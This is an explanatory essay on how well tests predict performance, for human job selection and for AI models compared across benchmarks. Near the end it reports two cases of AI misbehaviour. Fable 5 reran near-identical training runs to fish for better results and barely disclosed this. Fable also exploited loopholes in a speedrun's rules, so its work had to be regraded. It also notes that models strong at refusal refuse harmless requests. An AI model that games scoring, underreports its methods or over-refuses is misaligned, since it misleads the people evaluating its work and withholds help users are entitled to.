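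The psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued in 1977 that much of the variation was a statistical artefact. Small studies give scattered results even when nothing real differs between them. In one large set of older American studies, according to Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, the average correlation was 0.25 and the average study covered 75 people. Suppose the true correlation had been exactly 0.25 at every workplace. The standard error, which measures how far chance moves a result, would be about

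$$\frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{N-1}} = \frac{1-0.25^2}{\sqrt{74}} \approx 0.11.$$

About 95% of studies would then report a correlation between 0.04 and 0.46, and about four in ten would fail to reach statistical significance. Someone comparing two of these studies could easily decide that the test worked at one company and not at the other.

Results also vary because supervisors rate people more consistently in some workplaces than in others, and because some workplaces have a narrower range of test scores. Schmidt and Hunter subtracted the variation they expected from such sources and often found little left. They concluded that an employer could rely on a test that had worked for similar jobs elsewhere, a conclusion known as *validity generalization*.

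Validity still varies between settings, though. After allowing for statistical artefacts, Sackett's group estimates that tests of general mental ability have an average validity of 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.14 between settings, so the middle 80% of settings fall between roughly 0.13 and 0.49. An employer can expect such a test to be of some use almost anywhere, but its validity in a particular setting may differ substantially from the average.

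### How 0.28 became 0.51

In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter summarised the evidence on 19 selection methods in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* and put the validity of general mental ability at 0.51. That figure is for jobs of medium complexity and came from Hunter's earlier analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of tests used by the US Employment Service. The observed correlation in those jobs was 0.28, and two corrections raised it to 0.51.

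The first allows for noise in the ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree, and Hunter assumed a correlation of 0.60 between their ratings. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of that figure estimates what it would be if the ratings had no such noise:

$$\frac{0.28}{\sqrt{0.60}} \approx 0.36.$$

The second correction is for range restriction. Where scores lie close together, differences in performance owe more to everything the test leaves out. Suppose that performance rises in a straight line with the score, with the same scatter around the line at every score. If we scale both measures to a spread of 1 among employees, the score accounts for $r^2$ of the variance in performance and other things account for $1-r^2$. Among applicants, whose scores are $U$ times as spread out, the score's contribution grows to $U^2r^2$ while the scatter stays the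 same. The correlation among applicants is therefore

$$r_{\text{applicants}} = \frac{Ur}{\sqrt{U^2r^2 + 1 - r^2}}.$$

Hunter estimated $U$ at about 1.5. With $r = 0.36$, the formula gives 0.50, close to Hunter's 0.51. The formula assumes that the same straight line relates scores to performance among people who never got the job, whose performance nobody has seen.

### The case against the correction

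Sackett's group accepts the formula but disputes the value of $U$. Calculating $U$ requires the spread of scores among applicants, which the GATB studies didn't have. Hunter instead used the spread among employees pooled from many different jobs.

The group's main objection is that the employers had not used the test to hire anyone. Most of the studies were *concurrent*, meaning researchers tested people who already worked there. In a *predictive* study, researchers test people first and measure their performance later. If the employer hires the highest scorers after the test, the range of scores can shrink a great deal. Employees in a concurrent study were hired some other way, perhaps through an interview, so the range of their test scores shrinks only to the extent that interview results correlate with test scores.

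If $r_{zx}$ is the correlation between the test and the method the employer actually used, and $u_z$ is the share of the original spread on that method that remains after hiring, the share that remains on the test is

$$u_x = \sqrt{1 - r_{zx}^2(1-u_z^2)}.$$

If an employer hires the top half of applicants using some selection method, the hires' scores on that method have about 60% of the spread of all applicants' scores. If that method correlates 0.5 with the test, the hires' test scores keep 92% of the applicants' spread. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation much above 0.5 between different kinds of selection method. The table applies the formula from the previous section to each case.

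| How the employer chose staff | Spread of test scores left | $U$ | A correlation of 0.36 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 100% | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Top half on a method that correlates 0.5 with the test | 92% | 1.09 | 0.39 |
| Top half on the test itself | 60% | 1.67 | 0.54 |
| Hunter's estimate | 67% | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Hunter's estimate can be right only if the employers chose staff by something that correlated at least 0.8 with the GATB, which Sackett and colleagues consider implausible.

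They found the same mistake elsewhere. A European meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) took its correction factor of 1.61 from 20 of its 120 studies and applied it to all of them, although about 78% had tested current employees. Together with the correction for noisy ratings, this raised an observed correlation of 0.29 to 0.62. When the researchers lacked a sound estimate of restriction, they made no correction, because they considered a slight underestimate better than a large overestimate. They combined the American and European data on this basis and got 0.31. Part of the drop from 0.51 is because the new figure covers jobs of every complexity.

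Newer studies have found even lower correlations. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), a meta-analysis which Sackett co-authored, pooled 153 samples from this century with 40,740 people. The average observed correlation was 0.16, or 0.22 after correcting for noisy ratings and, in the predictive studies only, for range restriction. In the simple model of the previous section, someone who scores above the median on the test has a 67% chance of also being above the median in the job if the correlation is 0.51, but a 57% chance if it is 0.22.

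### What the critics say

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenge the inference that if the people studied were already employees, their scores were barely restricted. They describe settings in which current employees' scores would be substantially restricted. This could happen, for example, if an employer had hired one applicant in ten using a method very similar to the test. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, agree that such settings exist but consider them uncommon.

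Data can partly settle this. *A reply to commentaries* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2023) applies Hunter's method to a newer set of GATB studies of about the same size, adjusting for the fact that applicants to one job are more alike than the whole workforce. It estimates that the spread of scores was only 6% greater among applicants than among employees, compared with Hunter's estimate of 50%. For the older studies, a reanalysis by Jesús Salgado and Silvia Moscoso found less restriction than Hunter had. With the same adjustment, it implies that the spread among employees was 86% of that among applicants, which raises the corrected validity from 0.36 to about 0.41. So making no correction probably understates validity in the older data, but by much less than Hunter's correction overstates it.

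Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, question the use of supervisors' opinions to measure performance, a problem that better estimates of $U$ can't solve. Supervisors may see little of the work and like some employees more than others. Using data that Hunter had gathered outside the GATB programme, Cucina and Hayes compared ratings with hands-on tests, in which an observer scores people doing tasks from the job. Ability correlated 0.27 with the ratings and 0.49 with the hands-on tests. Neither figure includes a correction for range restriction, so the gap doesn't depend on how that dispute is resolved. They also note that reasoning scores correlated 0.27 with how well people shot a handgun at a stationary target. They argue that it would be odd if reasoning mattered more for shooting than for doing a whole job.

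Sackett's group replies that it never regarded supervisors' ratings as all that matters. It also distinguishes maximum performance, when people briefly try their hardest, from typical performance, which they sustain over months. Someone repairing a radio in front of an examiner will probably concentrate. Cucina and Hayes doubt that hands-on tests capture only maximum performance, because personality also predicts the results. The two correlations are still compatible, since an ability test may be a fairly good guide to whether someone can repair the radio but a poor guide to whether their supervisor will be pleased with them months later.

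It is also unclear which population employees should be compared with. Cucina and Hayes point out that job centres used the GATB to advise unemployed people, who resembled the workforce as a whole, so the workforce's full range of scores suited that purpose. An employer choosing among qualified applicants sees a narrower range. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found that applicants for the same occupation had become more alike in ability. They attribute this to rising education and to employers using degrees as a proxy for ability. A test adds less when a degree requirement has already removed most of the low scorers. They estimate that range restriction corrections are now minimal in about 75% of cases.

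The dispute continues. *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions* (Schoen, 2023) rejects any use of corrected figures for selection. Six critics of the lower estimates, including Cucina, Hayes and Oh, jointly published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025). For predicting supervisors' ratings among today's applicants, the evidence favours a figure between 0.2 and 0.3. The 0.51 is more defensible as an estimate of how well ability predicts skill at the tasks themselves.

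Neither figure is much use for predicting rare disasters. If one employee in a thousand makes a catastrophic mistake each year, there is a 93% chance that a year-long study of 75 people will include no such mistake. An employer who rejects low scorers to prevent catastrophes is assuming that scores predict catastrophic mistakes as they predict ordinary performance.

### Tests that resemble the job

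*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the 1998 and 2022 estimates. The last column of this excerpt gives the value that validity should exceed in nine out of ten settings.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
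| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same planned questions, often about how they handled a particular situation at work. A work sample is a piece of the job itself, such as fixing a fault or drafting a letter. Methods tied to the specific job now rank highest as predictors of job performance, which supports the common-sense view that a task predicts performance better the closer it is to the role.

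More direct evidence comes from comparing tests of the same type that differ in how closely they match the job. Across 164 studies of job knowledge tests, the average observed correlation with performance was 0.22. Some of these studies tested people on a different job, for example by giving stenographers a mechanical test. In the 59 studies whose test matched the job, the average was 0.31. Personality questionnaires also predict performance better when their questions are about behavior at work instead of behavior in general. For emotional stability, the estimate rises from 0.09 to 0.23.

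Even work samples, the tests most like the job, predict ratings barely better than an ability test does, perhaps because both show people at their best for an hour. Work samples are also useless for choosing beginners whom the employer plans to train. The estimates in the table come from different jobs and people, so small differences between them mean little.

Employers can predict job performance better by combining methods. Using the new estimates, Sackett and colleagues calculated that a weighted combination of six methods would have a validity of 0.61, or 0.56 without the ability test. On the old estimates, dropping the ability test would have lowered validity from 0.66 to 0.46. The case for relying mainly on ability tests in hiring is therefore much weaker than it looked in 1998, although the estimated validity of the full combination is only slightly lower.

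The figure for integrity tests, which ask about honesty and attitudes to theft, is an average of two conflicting meta-analyses, each covering about 7,000 job applicants. The group calculated a validity of 0.44 from one and 0.18 from the other, and researchers who tried to reconcile them could not explain the difference. One option is to observe honesty directly instead of asking about it.

### Is a child who cheats in one place dishonest in another?

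In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in classrooms, at home, in athletic contests and at party games. They published the results in *Studies in Deceit* (1928). In one test, the researchers secretly copied pupils' answers, then returned the papers with a key so that the pupils could mark their own work. Any changed answer was evidence of cheating. In another, children had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, and a very good score meant that the child had probably peeked.

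In Hartshorne and May's studies, children who cheated in one way were only slightly more likely than others to cheat in a different way, with correlations averaging about 0.2. But copying from the answer key on one general knowledge test correlated nearly 0.8 with copying on a similar test months later. The researchers concluded that honesty was less a single trait than a collection of habits tied to particular situations.

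In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel extended the argument to personality in general. He observed that correlations between a trait measure and behaviour in a particular situation seldom exceeded about 0.3, and doubted that broad traits explained much of what people do. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of a person. When he averaged people's behaviour over many days, the averages were far more stable than their behaviour on any one day.

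A little algebra shows how both could be right. Suppose that any two acts correlate $r = 0.2$ across people. The correlation between the average of $k$ acts and the average of $k$ others is

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r},$$

which for 20 acts is 0.83. But the correlation between the average of 20 acts and one further act is

$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)r}} \approx 0.41,$$

and no number of past acts can raise it above $\sqrt{r}$, or about 0.45. A long and varied record can therefore tell an employer a good deal about how honest someone will be on the whole, and much less about what they will do on the one afternoon when the safe is open. One act of cheating at school predicts little about either. For a job with one particular temptation, the best evidence is how the candidate behaved when they last faced it.

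These figures describe children in American schools a century ago. They may not hold for adults and, like human correlations between abilities, can't simply be applied to machines.

### Marital infidelity and misconduct at work

John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Gonzalo Maturana tested a much longer inference in *Personal Infidelity and Professional Conduct in 4 Settings* (2019), asking whether people who cheat on their spouses are also more likely to break the rules at work. They measured infidelity using leaked customer records from Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. They searched the records for police officers, financial advisers, defendants in white-collar cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and senior executives, about 11,000 people in all.

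People with a record of misconduct were significantly more likely to have used the site than matched people of similar age, sex and experience who had no such record. Companies whose chief executive or chief financial officer had used it were more than twice as likely to have engaged in misconduct. A wide range of regional, company and cultural differences did not explain the link.

This is good evidence that private and professional conduct are related, but weaker evidence that dishonesty connects them. Paying for an affair through a website requires a willingness to take risks as well as to deceive, and people careless enough to leave evidence of an affair may also leave evidence of misconduct at work. People who had affairs without the site, and employees whose misconduct nobody discovered, are counted as clean in these data.

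Even a doubled risk is weak evidence about one person. Suppose that 5% of officers commit serious misconduct, and that 4% of those officers and 2% of the rest have an account on the site. An officer with an account then has about a 10% chance of being an offender, and an officer without one has a 4.9% chance, barely below the original 5%. If a police force dismissed every officer with an account, about nine in ten of those dismissed would not be offenders, and the force would still employ 96% of the offenders.

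## Do AI systems that do well on one benchmark do well on others?

Psychologists can compare human workers' test scores with their supervisors' ratings. Researchers have no comparable stock of job ratings for AI systems, but they do have benchmark scores for hundreds of models, and models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. It is harder to say why, or whether this helps someone decide if a particular system is good enough for a particular job.

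### The case for a general factor

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores follow a bell curve, these correlations mean that the better of two models on one benchmark has about an 80% chance of being better on another in the same category, and about a 75% chance on one in a different category.

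Factor analysis looks for the smallest number of hidden quantities that could produce such a pattern. Suppose each score depends on one hidden ability and otherwise on things peculiar to that benchmark. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their *loadings*, which measure how strongly each depends on the hidden ability. If maths and coding correlate 0.72, maths and science 0.63, and coding and science 0.56, the loading for maths follows from

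$$\lambda_{\text{maths}}^2 = \frac{0.72 \times 0.63}{0.56} = 0.81,$$

which makes it 0.9. The loadings for coding and science are 0.8 and 0.7. Three loadings can fit three correlations exactly, so this example proves nothing. Twelve benchmarks have 66 correlations and only 12 loadings, so a good fit there is informative.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed twelve benchmarks from a leaderboard whose operator tests every model in the same way. The data covered 421 configurations (each one model at one reasoning-effort setting), 96 of which had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu extracted three factors, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. Only one factor passed a standard check against factors produced from random numbers. The four benchmarks that imitate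 paid work or the use of software tools, including GDPval (professional tasks) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work), did not form a separate factor.

The psychologist Charles Spearman described the same pattern in human test scores in 1904. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first principal component, a weighted sum of scores chosen to capture as much of their variation as possible, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. In Zhu's data it accounts for 79%. The two figures come from very different populations, so the higher figure for AI models doesn't necessarily mean that they have a stronger general ability than people do.

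### Newer and larger models are better at most things

If someone tested children aged 4 to 16 on vocabulary, arithmetic and throwing a ball, the three scores would correlate strongly, because older children are better at all three. The correlations would be much weaker among ten-year-olds alone. A leaderboard is like the group with the wide age range because, as Krakauer points out, early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

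Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the dominant factor ($R^2 = 0.505$). The effect on a single pair of benchmarks follows from the formula for a *partial correlation*, the correlation that remains after removing what a third variable explains. If two benchmarks correlate $r$ with each other and $d$ with release date, it is

$$r_{\text{partial}} = \frac{r - d^2}{1 - d^2}.$$

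With $r = 0.79$ and $d = 0.7$, close to Zhu's figures, the result is 0.59. This figure is more relevant to a buyer choosing among models released at about the same time.

When Zhu removed the effect of release date from all twelve benchmarks and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval running from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. When Zhu counted each model once instead of once per setting, the drop was 24.1 points. Later models really are better, and adjusting for release date removes that improvement too. Zhu advises comparing models from the same release window.

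Size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 openly available models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, ranging from 0.93 for two tasks about recalling attributes from a list to 0.11 for judging statements about sport and working out who is lying. After Kearns removed the effect of size, measured by the number of adjustable values in a model, the average fell to 0.48 and a few correlations became slightly negative. The better of two models on one task would also be better on another about 73% of the time before this adjustment and 67% after, compared with 50% by chance.

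Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor, which held 72% of the shared variance, is best explained as a proxy for size. This claim seems too strong. In Kearns's own analysis, the dominant factor broke up into three smaller ones after a mathematical transformation of the scores, whether or not the model of the data included size. A similar transformation of Zhu's data had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 92%. The number and strength of the factors thus depend heavily on technical choices. Size was also a poor predictor by itself. When Kearns hid one task and predicted its scores, the average squared error was 3.56 using size alone and less than half that using scores on the other tasks, so those scores must carry information that size does not.

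The number of models in such studies also overstates the amount of evidence. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed over 4,000 models from the same public leaderboard and noted that many were modified copies of a few base models, so the entries are far from independent. They linked about 40% of the variation in scores to model size. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark fitted their data well. They also found that improvement with size on one benchmark could go with worse performance on another.

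### What a single score leaves out

Zhu also tested how well one could predict a model's score on a benchmark without running it, by hiding each of the four work-related benchmarks in turn and predicting its scores from the other eleven. Release timing and scale alone explained 46% of the variation, the average of the eleven scores explained 77%, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors' gain over the average was small but statistically reliable with the methods that fitted best. With methods based on decision trees, the average predicted better.

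So a single index accounts for most of the variation in scores, and some of the rest is not noise. But each time Zhu hid one of the four work-related benchmarks, the eleven predictors included the other three. Zhu did not hide all four at once, which would have shown how well academic tests alone predict scores on simulated office work, though not how well they predict performance in actual office work.

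Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns in benchmark scores beyond a general factor. The first component, which is the general factor, captured about half the variance in its data. A second, much smaller component was only just distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at using a computer to carry out tasks and relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. This profile turned out to fit Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, and GPT-5 was among the lowest.

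The post describes two worlds that would produce almost the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on a single ability, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities that each need their own work, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers can afford to work on them all. The difference matters a great deal for an unusual job. A county archive that wants a model to read eighteenth-century parish registers would benefit from general progress in the deep world, but in the contingent world it might have to wait until a developer decided to work on that task.

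Epoch AI counted the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further effort. Anthropic's models have since overcome that weakness. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, as recently as early 2026. Fable 5 later led OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored about 75%. This change could happen in either world, since Anthropic may have worked on mathematics specifically or on something more general. Distinguishing the two worlds requires experiments that train a model on one task and test it on another.

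### Eight tasks that need common sense

The average correlation between benchmarks can hide large differences between pairs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether four well-known tests of common sense predicted performance on eight other tasks that seem to need it. In one of the four, HellaSwag, the model has to pick the plausible continuation of an everyday situation. The eight tasks included recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and keeping track of what happens to objects in a story. The study covered 23 open models from six families.

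The tests consistently predicted performance well on only two of the eight tasks: False Beliefs, which concerns characters who are mistaken about the facts, and TRIP, which concerns the consequences of physical actions. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with False Beliefs. The tests helped a little in predicting performance on presupposition, which is what a sentence takes for granted. For three more tasks, the benefit depended on how Gevers and Daelemans measured performance. The tests did not help predict how models from an unfamiliar family would do at sarcasm or at a task about speakers' emotions and attitudes.

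A model's rank on a commonsense test differed from its rank on one of the eight tasks by six places on average. If the 23 models had been ranked at random, the average difference would have been about 7.7 places. Picking a model for its commonsense score would therefore have worked only a little better than picking one at random, at least for a typical task in this set.

The models in the study ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Such a wide range should inflate correlations, which makes the weak ones more striking. But some tasks had very few questions. The task about emotions and attitudes had 31, so chance alone typically moves a score by up to 9 percentage points, which hides some of any real relationship. When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for size, family and scores on tests unrelated to common sense, no correlation remained statistically significant. With only 23 models,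 this is weak evidence that commonsense tests measure nothing specific to common sense.

They also checked whether repairing a test makes it a better predictor, using existing revisions of all four tests. Some revisions removed the faulty questions and others reworded the questions. The new versions were no better at predicting the eight tasks. The reworded WinoGrande was much worse at predicting False Beliefs, with a correlation of 0.35, so improving a test can make it a worse guide to a particular role.

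### Scores for safety

The evidence for one common factor is much weaker among benchmarks meant to measure dispositions, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests or to judge people by stereotypes. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of reasoning correlated with tests of knowledge about as strongly as with each other. But safety benchmarks that shared a label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often correlated weakly with one another, and some correlations were close to zero or negative. A model's rank on one bias test may therefore be a poor guide to its rank on another.

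Some safety tests correlated more strongly with ability than with other safety tests. One question in BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their ranks on reasoning tests than with their ranks on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, so a buyer may mistake what is largely a reasoning score for evidence of fairness.

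Scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour had strong negative correlations with ability, so ability could account for much of the variation in these scores too. The negative sign alone doesn't show that more capable models behave worse, because some safety benchmarks give points for bad answers.

Models that scored well at refusing harmful requests tended to score badly at answering harmless ones, which was the clearest separation between benchmarks. One would expect this, because a tendency to refuse can be too strong as well as too weak. For example, a pharmacist's assistant built on the model with the best refusal score might decline to say how much paracetamol is safe.

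Some of the weak correlations between safety tests are not due to flaws in the tests. Privacy, for instance, may cover several unrelated habits, in which case scores on good tests of it should correlate weakly. Either way, someone judging a deployment could not use a good score on one of these habits to support a claim about the others.

### The jaggedness index

A strong general factor might seem to show that AI models are not jagged after all. But the two ideas involve different comparisons. A correlation between benchmarks compares models with each other, and jaggedness compares them with people. Suppose that model $m$'s score on task $i$, measured in human standard deviations, is

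$$z_{mi} = g_m + c_i,$$

where $g_m$ is how good the model is in general and $c_i$ is how well or badly the task suits AI models as a group. All models then rank in the same order on every task, and every correlation is 1. Yet if $c_i$ is +2 for algebra and −2 for reading a clock, every one of the models is far better at algebra than at clocks by human standards.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. But when they gave models and 11 people a game that involves finding tokens hidden in boxes, the two groups had trouble with different parts of it. People struggled to remember which boxes they had opened, but scored almost perfectly once they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record, yet several still did very badly when the boxes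 appeared only as a picture. Adding a written description that contained no new information raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99.

To put a number on such unevenness, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a *jaggedness index*. It starts by expressing a model's score $x_i$ on each task as a distance from the human average $\mu_i$, in units of the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$. It limits each value to a range from $-C$ to $C$, with $C$ equal to 3, for example, so that one enormous lead doesn't swamp the rest:

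$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right).$$

The index is the standard deviation of these values across the $N$ tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i - \bar z'\right)^2}.$$

A model scores 0 if it is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them, so a model that is bad at everything could score 0. Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two of Google's Gemini models and two benchmarks, a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

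| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks and has a more even profile. Morris and colleagues offer this comparison only as an illustration, and it can't support much more. With two tasks, $J$ is half the gap between the two values, so the whole fall from 1.50 to 0.91 reflects one model catching up on one kind of puzzle. If both models also scored 1 standard deviation below average on a third task, $J$ would fall only from 1.41 to 1.35.

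The tests also limit how far above the human average a model can score. The competition has 15 questions, and humans average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so a perfect score is only 2.50 standard deviations above average. On the puzzles, a perfect score is 1.57 standard deviations above average. A model with perfect scores on both tests would therefore have a jaggedness index of 0.47 because of how human scores are distributed. The comparison groups also differ, since Morris and colleagues compare the models with expert humans in mathematics but with people in general on the puzzles. An index based on dozens of tasks would be more informative, but its value would still depend on who chose the tasks. Someone hiring for a specific role would learn more from the separate values for the tasks in that role.

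### Unevenness at the frontier

The weaknesses of one generation of models are a poor guide to those of the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed people on an earlier ARC-AGI test, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The clearest gaps are now in long, open-ended work.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI built around SDPO, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to have seen it in training. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and asked it to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Models of this generation could already do difficult mathematics. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI model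 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos had both solved a long-standing problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Neither model's method came close to SDPO, the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training, and after adjusting for that the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs so that luck would raise their best score. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up.

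The failure evidently reflects difficulty in carrying out ideas as well as a lack of original ones. Two newer models did not fully match SDPO either, although they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a method based on a partial version of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the technique and gave up after several bad results.

This is only one test with one target. SDPO is also a demanding standard, because it is a human success that somebody chose to publish. Most researchers given 3,000 hours of processor time would not invent something as good, and the test had no human group for comparison. Results on related tasks are better. In an experiment by Prime Intellect, an AI company, agents tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, though none of the runs produced a fundamentally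 new method. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable cut the record time for training an image classifier from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds. Fable also exploited loopholes in the rules, so people had to regrade its work.

All three tasks could be called AI research, yet the same model beat the human record on one and achieved almost nothing on another. A plausible reason is that the speed contests have a clear score and many known tricks to combine. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly describes agents as capable at tasks whose results are easy to verify, but lacking the creativity and judgment for open-ended research. The gap may not last long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that public models were improving fast at work relevant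 to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

### From a rank to a standard

Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single index of general capability. In November 2026, it tried six models on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

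The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, to a standard that a paying client would accept. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Fable 5 also beat GPT-5.5 on FrontierMath, so those two ranked in the same order in mathematics and freelance work, although even Fable 5 failed at 84% of the projects.

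A rank is useful to a buyer who has already decided to use a model and has to choose which. Even then, it helps less than the published correlations suggest because the models under consideration tend to be alike, just as a test is less useful to an employer choosing among similar applicants. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 across all models, but scores on the first are only half as spread out among the recent, strong models on the buyer's shortlist, the formula for range restriction gives a correlation of about 0.54 within the shortlist. Differences at the top of a leaderboard are also often small, so buyers may do better to try the top five models on the work they need done than to pick the first.

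A model's rank can't show whether it is ready for a role until someone measures at least a few models in that role and sees where the required standard falls. Benchmark scores can then predict, within some margin of error, whether other models would meet the standard. In Zhu's test, predictions from the average of the other benchmarks were typically off by 0.47 standard deviations. If errors of that size follow a bell curve, a model's predicted score must be about 1.1 standard deviations above the standard for a buyer to be 99% confident that the model meets it. The margin for an actual job would almost certainly have to be wider, because Zhu was predicting one benchmark from eleven others that the same operator ran in the same way.

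## Experiments that train one task and test another

A buyer choosing among finished models needs only a correlation between tasks, but a teacher or AI developer who wants to improve a candidate also needs to know whether training on one task improves performance on another. Children who are good at chess may also be good at mathematics even if chess taught them none, perhaps because bright children take to both. Testing whether chess lessons help requires assigning them at random. *Chess in Schools* (2016), by John Jerrim and colleagues, reports a trial that did this with 100 English primary schools. Half the schools gave their nine- and ten-year-olds about 30 hours of chess. A year later, those children did no better in mathematics than the others. A headteacher could still use chess ability to help choose a maths team, but shouldn't expect chess lessons to improve the team's mathematics.

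Training can also ruin a correlation that used to be good. Suppose an agency picks translators with a vocabulary test, which works because people who know rare words have usually read a lot. If the word list leaks, applicants can learn it in an evening. Let the test's original correlation with performance in the role be $r$, and suppose that coaching raises scores by amounts that vary between applicants and have nothing to do with how well they translate. If this adds $v$ times the variance that the scores had before, the correlation becomes

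$$r' = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1+v}}.$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $v = 1$, it falls to 0.35. If coaching instead raises everyone's score by the same 10 points, the agency can still rank the applicants, but if it keeps its old pass mark, it will admit people who would have failed before and whose translation hasn't improved.

### Near and far transfer in people

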